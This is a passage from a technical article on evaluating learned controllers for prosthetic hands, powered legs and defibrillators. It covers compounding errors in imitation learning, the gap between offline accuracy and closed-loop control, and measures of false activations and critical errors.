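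Let T be the number of decisions in a run, and let e be the probability that the model's decision is wrong, meaning that it differs from the expert's, in the situations that the expert encounters. If wrong decisions had no effect on later inputs, the expected number of them in a run would be T × e.

Now assume the opposite extreme, in which the model never recovers from its first error and gets every later decision wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation for this case. For the first error to come at step t, the model must make t − 1 correct decisions and then a wrong one, which has probability e(1 − e)^(t−1). It then loses that step and all the remaining ones, or T − t + 1 steps in total. The expected cost is the sum over all possible times of the first error:

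Σ (T − t + 1) · e · (1 − e)^(t−1), for t = 1 to T

Since (1 − e)^(t−1) is never more than 1, the sum is at most e · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e · T(T + 1)/2, which is at most T²e. The cost also can't exceed T, because a run can lose at most T steps.

A model that is 99.99% accurate offline has e = 0.0001, and 25 seconds of use at 40 decisions a second gives T = 1,000. If errors stay isolated, the model is expected to make 0.1 wrong decisions per run, or one in every ten runs. The T²e limit is 100 wrong decisions per run, a thousand times more. The sum itself comes to about 48, because roughly 9.5% of runs contain an error and those runs, on average, get about half their steps wrong.

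Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general theorem as

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²e

where J is the expected total cost of a run. The theorem assumes a run of fixed length, a cost between 0 and 1 for each step, and an error rate averaged over the situations that the expert encounters. It assumes nothing about how the surroundings respond to a mistake, so it has to cover the worst case. It is an upper limit and doesn't predict what a typical system will do. Some problems do produce costs that grow this way, however. Ross and colleagues cite one in which a model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use has only its own previous prediction to go on. With the numbers above, their formula for that case gives about 47 mistakes.

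A second theorem covers tasks in which recovery is possible. Let u be the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + uTe

If the expert could undo any mistake in five steps, the limit in the example would be 0.5. But e is now stricter, because it is the error rate in the situations that the model itself gets into. The limit is therefore as low as 0.1 only if any mistake can be undone in one step and the model is as accurate after a mistake as before it. A test on the expert's recordings checks neither condition.

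Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, is to collect training data while the model is in control. The expert labels each situation the model gets into with the correct decision, the researcher adds these examples to the training set, and the process repeats. This teaches the model how to recover from its mistakes, so it helps only if recovery is possible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* points out that in the worst case, access to an expert during training can't improve on plain imitation.

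These theorems don't apply directly to a prosthesis, because the wearer can correct the device at any moment. That usually keeps u small, but u is large when a mistake can't be undone, such as dropping a glass. Screen-guided calibration still shares the main weakness of plain imitation, because the user only follows prompts and the training data contain no corrections. Hariri and colleagues cite a controller that started with no data from its user and learned during use. In a cursor task, it outperformed a controller with screen-guided calibration despite having lower offline accuracy.

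### Nine controllers compared

An October 2026 study by Hariri and colleagues compared offline accuracy with closed-loop control in the same people. The sixteen participants each steered a cursor with nine controllers, six without calibration and three with it, in random order and without knowing which one they were using.

The cursor task follows Fitts' law, which relates the time it takes to reach a target to an index of difficulty:

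ID = log₂(A / W + 1)

where A is the distance to the target and W is its width. The easiest targets were 60 pixels wide and 600 pixels away, with an index of 3.46 bits, while the hardest were 24 pixels wide and 900 pixels away, at 5.27 bits. Participants had to keep the cursor inside the target for 0.75 seconds, and they attempted 36 targets with each controller.

| Controller | What distinguishes it | Offline accuracy | Targets reached | Path efficiency | Stopping distance |
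|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Data from 306 other people only | 71.3% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 10.3 px |
| Proto | Base, with training that groups examples of a gesture more tightly | 71.1% | 68.1% | 63.1% | 11.6 px |
| Triplet | Base, with training that matches the same gesture across people | 73.1% | 71.0% | 66.2% | 7.7 px |
| RestLoss | Base, with a heavier penalty for wrong movements, especially during rest | 71.2% | 70.8% | 64.6% | 6.7 px |
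| RunNorm | Base, with continual rescaling of each channel | 59.9% | 69.4% | 65.0% | 6.1 px |
| Segmented | Base, without the starts and ends of the training contractions | 72.7% | 72.7% | 64.2% | 9.0 px |
| Within-5 | A separate network, with five repetitions of each gesture from the user | 89.9% | 67.9% | 55.7% | 19.0 px |
| FT-1 | Base, fine-tuned on one repetition from the user | 84.4% | 68.2% | 58.3% | 21.1 px |
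| FT-5 | Base, fine-tuned on five repetitions from the user | 90.6% | 67.2% | 59.7% | 19.5 px |

Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance the cursor travelled. Stopping distance is how far the cursor went past the edge of the target after first entering it.

On average, participants reached 1.8 percentage points more targets without calibration, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.76). The effect size Hariri and colleagues report implies that this difference varied between people with a standard deviation of about 18 points. With sixteen people, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 points in favour of calibration to about 11 points against it, so the result doesn't establish that the two kinds of controller are equally reliable.

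The difference in cursor paths was much clearer. Every calibration-free controller did better than every calibrated one on path efficiency, stopping distance, changes of direction and overshoots. All sixteen participants did better with calibration-free control on a score that combined the four measures. Comparing FT-5 with Base is most informative because FT-5 started as a copy of Base. Fine-tuning raised offline accuracy by 19.3 points, but the share of targets participants reached rose by only 2.1 points, and their paths got worse on all four measures.

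Calibration also changed the speed settings, which complicates the comparison. The calibrated controllers set their speed thresholds from the participant's own contractions. The calibration-free controllers used thresholds from the 306 training users, and participants needed contractions about 2.2 times as strong to reach full speed as they did with calibration. Hariri and colleagues made the calibration-free cursor 20% faster to compensate, but later calculated that it would have needed to be more than twice as fast. Participants took 0.15 seconds less with calibration on the targets they reached, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

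Hariri and colleagues adjusted for cursor speed because a slower cursor is easier to stop, which could account for the better paths. The advantage in path efficiency was 7.0 points after the adjustment and 6.6 before, and the 9.5-pixel difference in stopping distance didn't change. The adjustment can't entirely rule out an effect of the speed settings, because with low thresholds a little leftover muscle tension keeps the cursor moving after the person has tried to stop, whatever the average speed. Hariri and colleagues accept that the settings may explain part of the difference between FT-5 and Base. The settings don't explain the extra changes of direction as easily, because direction depends on the class that the controller chose.

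The practice period may also have favoured the calibration-free controllers. Participants spent up to five minutes learning the task with Base, which had the same speed settings as the other five calibration-free controllers. Hariri and colleagues chose Base because it was identical for everyone, and because people who practised with their own calibrated model might have developed habits that suited only that model. But practising with Base could have had a similar effect, and randomising the order of the nine controllers afterwards doesn't remove any resulting advantage.

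The study's single session probably favoured calibration, as explained earlier, and none of its participants had an amputation. The study also used only one armband and one set of gestures, and eight of its nine controllers shared a network design.

Offline accuracy didn't predict the share of targets reached. The rank correlation was −0.27 across the nine controllers and 0.16 across participants, and the median within participants was 0.08. None of these was distinguishable from zero. Higher accuracy went with worse paths in 15 of 16 participants, but this relationship disappeared after adjusting for whether a controller was calibrated, so accuracy itself probably didn't make the paths worse.

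Hariri and colleagues suggest that calibration fits a model too closely to a few minutes of prompted contractions in one posture. People change their effort and strategy when they pursue a target, and a model trained on hundreds of users may be less affected by those changes. The researchers have not yet tested this directly, for example by comparing how stable each controller's output is during prompted and goal-directed movements.

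RunNorm scored low offline simply because of the order of the test recording. It continually estimates the average and spread of each channel, and the recording began with three seconds of rest, followed by one contraction of each kind. When the first contraction began, the estimates were therefore based almost entirely on relaxed muscle. Nobody uses a device in that fixed order, and in the cursor task RunNorm did about as well as the other calibration-free controllers. A researcher choosing between the six on offline accuracy would have rejected it.

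### Earlier evidence of a gap

Doubts about offline accuracy go back to at least 2005, when Lock, Englehart and Hudgins compared accuracy with usability in a virtual environment. *BioPatRec*, a 2013 paper about an open research platform of the same name, provided one of the best-known figures. Average accuracy was 91.2% on recordings and 65.3% in real time. The real-time figure covers only movements that participants completed, so it leaves out the worst failures. The completion rate was much closer to offline accuracy, at 80.4% compared with 89.1%. Completion rates by classifier ranged from 75.8% for a neural network to 87.3% for linear discriminant analysis.

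Accuracy can fall by different amounts for different classifiers between offline tests and real-time use, so offline scores may not identify the classifier that gives the best control. In *Real-Time and Offline Evaluation of Myoelectric Pattern Recognition*, Abbaspour, Naber and colleagues (2021) compared nine classifiers, with fifteen able-bodied people making ten hand and wrist movements. Linear discriminant analysis and a related method scored above 97% offline. A neural network scored about nine points lower offline but had the highest real-time accuracy, at 69.8%. A decision tree scored 92.2% offline and another neural network 81.0%, but both scored about 60% in real time. The best offline methods were still among the best in real time.

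Part of the fall from 97% to below 70% comes from differences between the tests. Abbaspour and colleagues removed the first and last 15% of each contraction from the offline data, whereas the real-time test included the start of each movement. They gave participants 10 seconds to obtain 20 correct labels, with a new label every 50 milliseconds. A classifier that was right 68% of the time, with randomly scattered errors, would produce 20 correct labels in about 1.5 seconds. But even the best methods left more than a quarter of movements incomplete, so some movements must have produced wrong labels almost continuously.

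*Translating Research on Myoelectric Control into Clinics* (Vujaklija, Roche and colleagues, 2017) compared offline accuracy with clinical tests in seven men with forearm amputations, who each wore a motorised hand with a powered wrist. To make the offline test realistic, the researchers recorded contractions in three arm positions, then trained on one position and tested on the other two. The participants then did two clinical tests with the prosthesis. The Southampton Hand Assessment Protocol times 26 tasks and gives a score of up to 100 for a healthy hand. In Box and Blocks, the person moves as many wooden blocks as possible over a barrier, usually in one minute.

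Offline accuracy did not strongly predict scores on either the Southampton test or the block test. Two men scored just under 40 on the Southampton test, one with an offline accuracy below 70% and the other above 85%. Two others had accuracies of 70% to 75% and scored 27 and 47. In the block test, a man with 89% accuracy on the three relevant hand movements moved 5 blocks, while another with 79% moved 12.

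Seven people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and Vujaklija and colleagues present their data as an illustration. People also differ in strength, skill and experience, which affects how many blocks they move with any controller. The classifier in the prosthesis was also trained on all three arm positions, so it was a better-trained version of the one that produced the offline score. The results from the method most laboratories use are more informative. When the researchers recorded without the prosthesis and tested in the training posture, offline accuracy averaged over 90%, but most of the men couldn't complete the clinical tests with a classifier trained that way until the researchers retrained it.

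Feedback can also compensate for a poor model. *Real-time robustness evaluation of regression based myoelectric control against arm position change* reports on three regression methods, which estimate a continuous movement instead of choosing a class. Some users controlled the device well even though their offline performance was below 40%. The paper attributes this to the user's interaction with the controller. A person can learn to counteract a consistent error, such as a cursor that always veers left.

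### Evidence that offline accuracy matters

*Offline Evaluation Matters* (Hinson, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion in a study of twelve non-disabled people. Higher offline accuracy correlated with more targets completed (r = 0.66), shorter completion times (r = −0.51), more direct paths (r = 0.74) and fewer overshoots (r = −0.79). Participants also rated the more accurate controllers more favourably.

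Hinson and colleagues varied accuracy deliberately. They used neural networks that estimate the angles of the wrist and the knuckles from four EMG channels, and measured offline performance as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean angle)

A perfect estimate scores 1, and always guessing the mean angle scores 0. For each person, the researchers stopped training one pair of networks at a score of about 0.4, another at 0.6 and a third at 0.8. Because the three resulting decoders had the same design, electrodes and task, the study is closer to a true experiment on offline accuracy than a comparison of unrelated algorithms would be.

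Participants used their muscles to move a virtual hand into a target posture. They had 20 seconds to bring both joints within 5 degrees of the target and hold them there for half a second. In a companion paper with the same design, Hinson and colleagues report that everyone did at least ten practice trials with each decoder and kept practicing if they were still improving. The order of the decoders varied systematically between people, so practice can't explain the best decoder's advantage.

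The companion paper compares the effort of using each decoder. With the best one, activity in three of the four muscles was not significantly higher than when motion-capture cameras tracked the real hand, whereas the weaker decoders generally required more activity. Less effort should delay fatigue, which changes the EMG signal. The best decoder also gave the highest completion rate while participants spelled words backwards, although the distraction reduced performance by a similar proportion with all three decoders.

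Research on brain-computer interfaces shows the same disagreement. *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* calls offline decoding an unreliable predictor of closed-loop performance, because a monkey that sees the decoder's output can change its response. In *Less is more*, how well a decoder reproduced the cursor movements in its training data was unrelated to how many targets people later hit (r = −0.03). But *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements* reports a neural network that outperformed linear methods both offline and in real time. In one monkey, it conveyed 2.15 bits per second in real time, compared with 1.70 for a strong linear method. The offline comparison used a simpler version of that method, so the baselines aren't identical.

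### What could explain the disagreement

The range of accuracies is the most obvious difference. Hinson and colleagues included a decoder at R² = 0.4, which an engineer would normally reject before anyone tried it. Other studies often compare algorithms that are all reasonably good, and a real relationship is harder to detect over a narrow range. If a correlation is r over the full range and a second study covers only a fraction k of the original spread, the expected correlation falls to

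r′ = r·k / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

provided that the relationship is linear and the scatter around it is constant. For r = 0.66 and a quarter of the spread, r′ is about 0.21. A study with a dozen people would usually miss that.

Offline accuracy may have failed to predict control among Hariri and colleagues' calibration-free controllers because five of the six were within 2 points of each other. That can't explain why the calibrated controllers, which were at least 11 points more accurate, gave no better control. The source of the extra accuracy is a likelier explanation. Hinson and colleagues' best decoder was a more fully trained version of the same network, using the same kind of data from the same person, whereas Hariri and colleagues gained accuracy by adding data from the session in which they also ran the offline test. Some of that gain may reflect how people contract their muscles when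 a screen prompts them, which is of little use in steering a cursor.

The type of control may matter too. In Hinson and colleagues' task, the network's estimate directly set the posture of the virtual hand, so random errors made the hand shake and could move it out of the 5-degree range. In the cursor task, the output set a direction and a speed, so a brief error moved the cursor slightly off course. This difference can't be the full explanation, because the study in which people with poor offline scores performed well also used continuous estimates.

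Vujaklija and colleagues asked whether people with higher offline accuracy do better in clinical tests, which depends partly on the person's skill. Engineers usually need to know which of two controllers will work better for the same person, and a weak correlation across people doesn't settle that. The correlations in Hinson and colleagues' study combine three decoders of very different quality, so they are little help in judging whether a gain from 93% to 95% is worth having. *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control* accepts that offline scores track online performance at a coarse level but advises against using them to choose an algorithm.

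Practice could reduce the differences between controllers if users learned to work around their faults. *Effect of User Practice on Prosthetic Finger Control* found that finger positions under EMG control became steadier between early and late blocks, without a significant change in muscle effort. An offline score calculated before practice can't include that improvement. However, the advantage of Hinson and colleagues' best decoder remained after practice, and people initially improved faster with it than with the middle one. Hariri and colleagues gave their participants much less time with each controller, and their results might have been different after a week.

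Other offline measurements may predict control better than accuracy does. *A Multi-Variate Approach to Predicting Myoelectric Control Usability* (2021) compared 32 metrics from training data with six aspects of online use and found that accuracy was a poor predictor. The best single predictor of throughput (speed and difficulty combined, in bits per second) was feature efficiency, which measures how well individual features separate the movements. Combining two other metrics, the spread of each movement's examples and the average strength of the signal, increased the predicted R² by 166%, which could mean a rise from 0.1 to 0.27 or from 0.3 to 0.8. The study was exploratory, and with so many metrics some will fit one group of users by chance, so the combination needs testing on new people before anyone uses it to choose a controller.

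## Unintended action and how to count it

Accuracy, whether measured offline or in real time, gives every error the same weight. A prosthetic hand makes one error if it stays still when its wearer wants to pick up a glass, and also one if it opens by itself while holding the glass. The second error is worse because the wearer can try again to pick up the glass but can't undo dropping it.

An unintended action is a movement, dose, shock or stimulation that the user did not intend or the patient's state did not call for, regardless of what the electrodes recorded. A false activation is an unintended action that begins while the device should be at rest.

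Safety engineers start from the controller's commands. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) describes a method for finding hazards in complex systems and lists four ways a controller can create one. The controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe command, give a potentially safe one too early or too late, or stop a command too soon or continue it too long. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) adds giving commands in the wrong order. Most of these have an equivalent in a prosthetic hand.

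| Event | Example | Is it an unintended action? |
|---|---|---|
| False activation | The hand opens while the wearer is resting | Yes |
| Wrong action | The wearer tries to close the hand and it opens | Yes, and the wearer also doesn't get the movement they wanted |
| Missed action | The wearer tries to close the hand and nothing happens | No |
| Late start | The hand closes half a second after the wearer tries to close it | Only if the wearer no longer wants it to close |
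| Late stop | The wearer relaxes and the hand keeps closing | The extra movement is, but it isn't a false activation |
| Hardware malfunction | An electrical fault runs the motor without a command | Yes, but the learned controller didn't cause it |

Researchers can measure a late stop as a time. In Hariri and colleagues' cursor task, the cursor overran the target's edge by the equivalent of 0.15 seconds of travel with calibrated controllers and 0.05 seconds with calibration-free ones.

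Hardware malfunctions need a separate count because retraining the model can't fix them. Sensor faults are harder to assign. If an electrode lifts off the skin and the classifier labels the resulting noise "hand open", the motor correctly follows the model's command. An engineer could fix this by improving either the electrode or the model's response to noise, so the event belongs in both the hardware count and the model-error count.

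### Three borderline cases

Suppose a sneeze tenses the forearm, and the signal looks exactly like the wearer's usual "hand close" contraction. The classifier identifies the contraction correctly and the hand closes. The wearer didn't want this, so it is an unintended action, and because the hand was at rest, it is also a false activation. A test would count it as an error if the label came from an on-screen prompt to rest, but might count it as correct if an expert labelled the muscle activity. If the two signals are identical, a better classifier can't separate them without other information, such as how long the contraction lasts.

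In another case, the wearer puts a hot drink on the table and tries to let go, but the hand opens half a second late. The wearer still wants the hand to open, so this is a late action and not an unintended one. It can still cause a burn if they have already begun to pull their arm back and the closed hand drags the cup along. If they have given up and lifted the cup again, the delayed command opens the hand and drops the cup. That is an unintended action, because the wearer's intention changed before the motor ran.

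A device can also injure someone while working as designed. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even if none of them has failed. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for the Powerheart, a family of automated external defibrillators, lists a shock to a bystander who is touching the patient as a potential harm. Such a shock can injure the bystander even when the patient needed it and the controller made no error. A specification may also allow some unintended actions. A defibrillator that must withhold the shock in 95% of the cases where a shock is wrong can still deliver it in one such case in 20.

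### How overall accuracy hides these errors

In *Offline Accuracy*, Ortiz Catalan, Rouhani and colleagues (2015) analysed why a single accuracy figure can be misleading in prosthesis research. They found that global accuracy, which combines the right and wrong yes-or-no answers for every movement, is biased because there are many more opportunities for a correct "no" than for a correct "yes", and classifiers almost always get the "no" answers right. This was true for every algorithm and movement they tested.

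With ten movements, for example, each window poses ten questions: is this hand open, is this hand close, and so on. If the classifier picks the wrong movement, it gets two answers wrong, one for the movement it chose and one for the movement it should have chosen. The other eight are correct, so it scores 80% on a window that would run the wrong motor. A classifier that picks the right movement in 70% of windows has a global accuracy of

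0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 80% = 94%

If the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly, it also answers "no" correctly about 97% of the time for each movement. Ortiz Catalan and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy separately for each class, along with precision and sensitivity, which take false predictions into account. However, none of the offline measures they studied predicted real-time performance.

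The accuracies in the previous sections count each window once, so they don't have this bias, but they still depend on how much rest the test contains. If someone rests their hand for 90% of the day, a controller that never triggers a movement is right 90% of the time.

Two defibrillators with almost the same accuracy can also make very different errors. In *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024) compared the results of an algorithm from Schiller, Didon's employer, with published results for one from Stryker. Both algorithms check during chest compressions for rhythms that need a shock, such as ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. The Schiller algorithm prompts a pause in compressions to confirm that it has detected such a rhythm, while the Stryker algorithm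 prompts one when its analysis is inconclusive.

| Algorithm | Accuracy | Missed fibrillation | Wrong shock advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiller | 98.0% | 35 of 409 | 3 of 1,465 |
| Stryker | 97.8% | 5 of 110 | 11 of 614 |

Most of the Schiller algorithm's errors were missed shocks, while most of the Stryker algorithm's were unnecessary shocks. The accuracies alone would suggest that the two algorithms behave the same way. The figures don't establish which algorithm is better, because the patients were different.

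### Measures that separate the errors

To tell the errors apart, researchers first define what counts as a positive. For a defibrillator it is advice to shock, and for a prosthesis it can be any command to move. Each decision the device makes is then a true positive (TP), a false positive (FP), a true negative (TN) or a false negative (FN).

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of necessary actions that the device took. It is the same as recall.
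- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of cases calling for no action in which the device did nothing.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the device's actions that were right.
- False activations per hour = number of false activations / hours in which the device should have been at rest.

HMP Global Learning Network's *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* describes an imaginary defibrillator that advises a shock for 95 of 100 rhythms that need one and withholds it for 990 of 1,000 that don't. Its sensitivity is 95%, its specificity 99% and its precision 95/105, or 90.5%. Its overall accuracy is 98.6%, but a device that never advised a shock would still score 90.9%.

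Precision changes with how often an action is needed, even if the algorithm stays the same. If a share π of cases need a shock,

precision = π · sensitivity / [π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · (1 − specificity)]

HMP Global Learning Network applies this to a device with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In one hospital study, 23% of adults with apparent cardiac arrest had a shockable rhythm, which gives a precision of 96.4%. Among children the share was 14%, which would give a precision of 93.6%. If the same algorithm monitored people who needed a shock in only one check out of 1,000, about 8% of its shocks would be correct. Intended actions also become rarer when a prosthesis moves from the laboratory, where the researcher keeps asking for movements, to the home, where the user mostly rests their hand.

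Specificity doesn't depend on how common the actions are, but it doesn't measure how many errors happen per hour. In a trial that the FDA summarises, 117 patients were attached to a Powerheart defibrillator for 1,138.8 hours. It wrongly detected a shockable rhythm 6 times and correctly rejected 1,065 other rhythms, a specificity of 99.4%. That is only one false detection in about 190 hours, because the trial counted fewer than one rejected rhythm an hour. With the same specificity, a prosthesis that makes 40 decisions a second would make 864 false decisions in every hour of rest.

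### From a percentage to an hourly rate

A controller that makes 40 decisions a second makes 144,000 an hour. If the wearer rests for the whole hour, even a specificity of 99.9% produces 144 false decisions, or more than two a minute.

One remedy is to run the motor only after several decisions in a row agree. If errors were independent, the chance that three given decisions were all false would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. The motor would then activate falsely about once every 6,900 hours, or about once every 14 months for someone who wore the prosthesis 16 hours a day.

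But the errors aren't independent. Neighbouring windows share 87.5% of their data, so whatever caused an error is usually still present in the next window. Suppose each false decision has a 0.75 probability of being followed by another. The lengths of runs of false decisions then follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/(1 − 0.75), or four decisions. The 144 false decisions an hour form 36 runs, of which 0.75², or about 56%, reach three decisions. That leaves about 20 false activations an hour, roughly 140,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

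| Decisions in a row required | Added delay | False activations per hour if errors are independent | False activations per hour if runs average four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 144 | 36 |
| 3 | 50 ms | 0.00014 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 ms | almost none | 11 |
| 9 | 200 ms | almost none | 3.6 |
| 14 | 325 ms | almost none | 0.9 |

The delay also applies to every movement the wearer intends. Requiring 14 decisions adds a third of a second to each grasp and still leaves nearly one false activation an hour.

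The average run of four wrong decisions is an assumption, and the longest runs matter most. A brief electrical disturbance stays in the classifier's window for about eight decisions, so if it caused the same error throughout, that error would pass a three-in-a-row test every time. Odeyemi and Zhang's results suggest that some errors last for a whole grasp, and no practical number of required repeats would stop those.

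A false decision doesn't always move the motor. In the speed formula that Hariri and colleagues used, a signal weaker than the low threshold gives a speed of zero, whichever class the model chooses. This prevents unintended movement when the arm is relaxed, but it helps less when someone is carrying a heavy bag or sneezing, because their muscles are active even though they don't want the hand to move.

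Offline tests are often too short to measure such rates. Hariri and colleagues scored each controller on three seconds of rest per participant, or 48 seconds across all sixteen. A controller with 36 false activations an hour would average about 0.5 in that time. Their test was meant to measure accuracy, and a few seconds of each movement can be enough for that, but a controller could do well on it and still move the device unintentionally every few minutes.

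Counting false activations outside the laboratory is easier than measuring accuracy there, because nobody needs to know which movement the wearer intended. The wearer can spend an hour doing something that shouldn't activate the hand, such as walking or talking, and every movement the hand makes counts as a false activation. The test has to last much longer than an hour to establish that false activations are rare.

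### Trading false activations for missed ones

A designer can reduce a device's false activations by requiring stronger evidence before it acts, but the device will then also miss more of the actions that people want. A defibrillator that advised a shock for everybody would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, as HMP Global Learning Network points out. The designer can usually choose a cut-off between this extreme and a device that never acts. Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) for every possible cut-off gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A better algorithm raises the whole curve, whereas changing the cut-off only moves the device along it.

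The best cut-off depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the wearer wants to move, A the cost of moving when they don't, and M the cost of staying still when they do. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) · A, and staying still costs p · M, so the device should act only if

p > A / (A + M)

If a false activation and a missed activation are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. It rises to 0.8 if a false activation is four times as bad, and to 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad.

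A rejection threshold turns every decision below a certain confidence into "no movement". It prevents false commands only to the extent that the model assigns low confidence to its wrong decisions. When the electrodes have moved and a familiar signal pattern now corresponds to a different intention, the model can assign high confidence to a wrong decision, and the false command passes the threshold.

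Rejection can also distort the published figures. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* concerns an algorithm that removes the effect of chest compressions from heart recordings. Some versions classify each recording twice, and if the two results disagree, the paper leaves the case out of both sensitivity and specificity. It reports the share of undecided cases separately. Without that share, readers couldn't tell whether a designer had raised both scores by having the device reject more hard cases.

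Voting and repeated analysis take more time instead of raising the threshold. Krasteva, Jekova and colleagues combined three successive analyses of the heart's rhythm during chest compressions and found that this improved performance, although the decision came 14 seconds after the analysis began. Rescuers can continue compressions during that delay, but it would make a prosthetic hand useless.

The value of a second analysis depends on how much new information it contains. In the Schiller defibrillator that Didon and colleagues studied, the first analysis takes 16 seconds and runs during chest compressions, which disturb the signal. If it detects a shockable rhythm, the rescuer stops and the device analyses five seconds of undisturbed signal. In 535 cases of asystole, in which the heart has almost no electrical activity and a shock doesn't help, the first analysis alone was right 86.5% of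 the time. With the second analysis, the device was right in every case. The share of fibrillations for which it advised a shock fell only from 92.9% to 91.4%. The two recordings don't overlap, and the second lacks the disturbance that caused many of the errors in the first. Neighbouring EMG windows, by contrast, overlap and contain the same disturbances.

With the confirmation step, a false alarm during compressions led to a pause rather than directly to a shock. Of 271 patients analysed during compressions, 76 had at least one unnecessary confirmation, and these confirmations interrupted compressions for a median of 10 seconds. Pausing compressions is bad for someone in cardiac arrest, but the algorithm's designers evidently considered it better than an unnecessary shock.

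Designers can also make training penalize some errors more than others. Cross-entropy, the usual training penalty for a classifier, is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct class. Hariri and colleagues' RestLoss controller doubles this penalty when the model chooses a wrong movement, and doubles it again if the person was resting, because they consider an incorrect movement worse for the user than no movement. If the model gave the correct class a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.6 for missing a movement, 3.2 for choosing the wrong movement and 6.4 for moving during rest, so a false activation has four times the weight of a missed one.

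The RestLoss and Base controllers had almost exactly the same offline accuracy, but with RestLoss participants reached 5.7 percentage points more targets and left each target less often after entering it, an average of 0.42 times compared with 0.57. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference in targets reached could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Hariri and colleagues measured cursor control but did not count false activations, so the experiment doesn't establish whether RestLoss's heavier penalty reduced them.

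### Critical errors in powered legs

A fixed penalty for each kind of error is still too simple, because the same error can be harmless at one moment and dangerous at another. NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014) describes how Zhang, Liu and Huang tested this with a motorised above-knee prosthesis. The controller in such a leg typically classifies the wearer's activity, then sets the knee's stiffness and damping for each phase of the step. If it misclassifies the activity, the knee gets the settings for a different task. If this happens as the foot takes the person's weight, the knee may bend too far. While the foot is in the air, the knee has no weight to support, but the toe may catch the ground if the knee bends too little.

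The researchers programmed errors into the prosthesis instead of waiting for the classifier to make them. Five able-bodied people and two people with above-knee amputations walked with it in a laboratory while it made four types of error, which varied in duration and in the phase of the step when they occurred. The researchers measured the participants' balance and asked how stable they felt.

Many errors made no difference to balance, and participants didn't even notice some of them, particularly short errors and those that came when the prosthesis wasn't carrying weight. Longer errors and errors under load were more noticeable. The disturbance also depended on how much the error changed the mechanical work at the knee,

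W = ∫ τ · ω dt

where τ is the torque at the knee and ω is how fast the joint turns. An error that makes the motor add or absorb much more energy than the person expects is more likely to disturb their balance. Zhang, Liu and Huang called the errors that matter for safe and confident walking "critical errors" and proposed them as a new measure for comparing recognition algorithms.

Counting critical errors can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Suppose someone takes 5,000 steps a day on a prosthetic leg. An algorithm that is wrong on 1% of steps makes 50 errors a day, and if 2% of those are critical, the wearer has one critical error a day. Another algorithm is wrong on only 0.5% of steps, but half of its errors are critical because they occur as the leg takes weight. It makes 25 errors a day, about 12 of them critical.

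The danger of an error also depends on which two activities the controller confuses. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, a review, notes that level walking and walking up a ramp need similar control, so confusing them often does little harm. Confusing level walking with going down stairs is much more likely to be dangerous, and can at worst cause a catastrophic loss of balance. The review suggests that this risk is why many commercial devices have the user switch modes manually, which is less convenient but unambiguous.

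A controller can choose the right mode at the wrong time. *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses* applies the same measure of work to transitions between activities. It takes the difference between the work at the knee when the leg switches at a safe moment and the work when it switches one or more phases of the step too early or too late, then divides that difference by the person's body weight. In Thomas's scheme, a mistimed switch is a potentially safe command given at an unsafe time. A test that checks only whether the leg eventually switched to the right mode would count it as correct.

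The evidence on critical errors comes from a small group of participants, only two of whom had an amputation. Feeling unstable in a laboratory also differs from falling on a wet pavement. The researchers chose when each error occurred, whereas a classifier in daily use may make most of its errors during transitions, when the signals are ambiguous. *Investigating the Association of Quantitative Gait Stability Metrics With User Perception* continues this work with seven people who have above-knee amputations. It looks for measures of walking that match what users perceive when the controller makes an error, which could allow a leg to detect dangerous errors without relying on reports from its wearer.

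### Goals for defibrillators

Defibrillators have had explicit goals for each kind of error since 1997, when the American Heart Association (AHA) published separate targets for different heart rhythms. Researchers still use these goals, and *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder*, from 2026, evaluates its results against them. The FDA summary gives the goals and the smallest test sample for each rhythm. The last column gives the lowest value that the one-sided 90% confidence limit may take, to allow for chance.

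| Rhythm | Correct response | Goal | Minimum sample | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | Shock | over 90% | 200 | over 87% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | over 75% | 50 | over 67% |
| Normal sinus rhythm | No shock | over 99% | 100 | over 97% |
| Asystole | No shock | over 95% | 100 | over 92% |
| Other non-shockable rhythms, such as atrial fibrillation | No shock | over 95% | 30 | over 88% |
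| Fine ventricular fibrillation | Uncertain | Report only | 25 | None |
| Other ventricular tachycardia | Uncertain | Report only | 25 | None |

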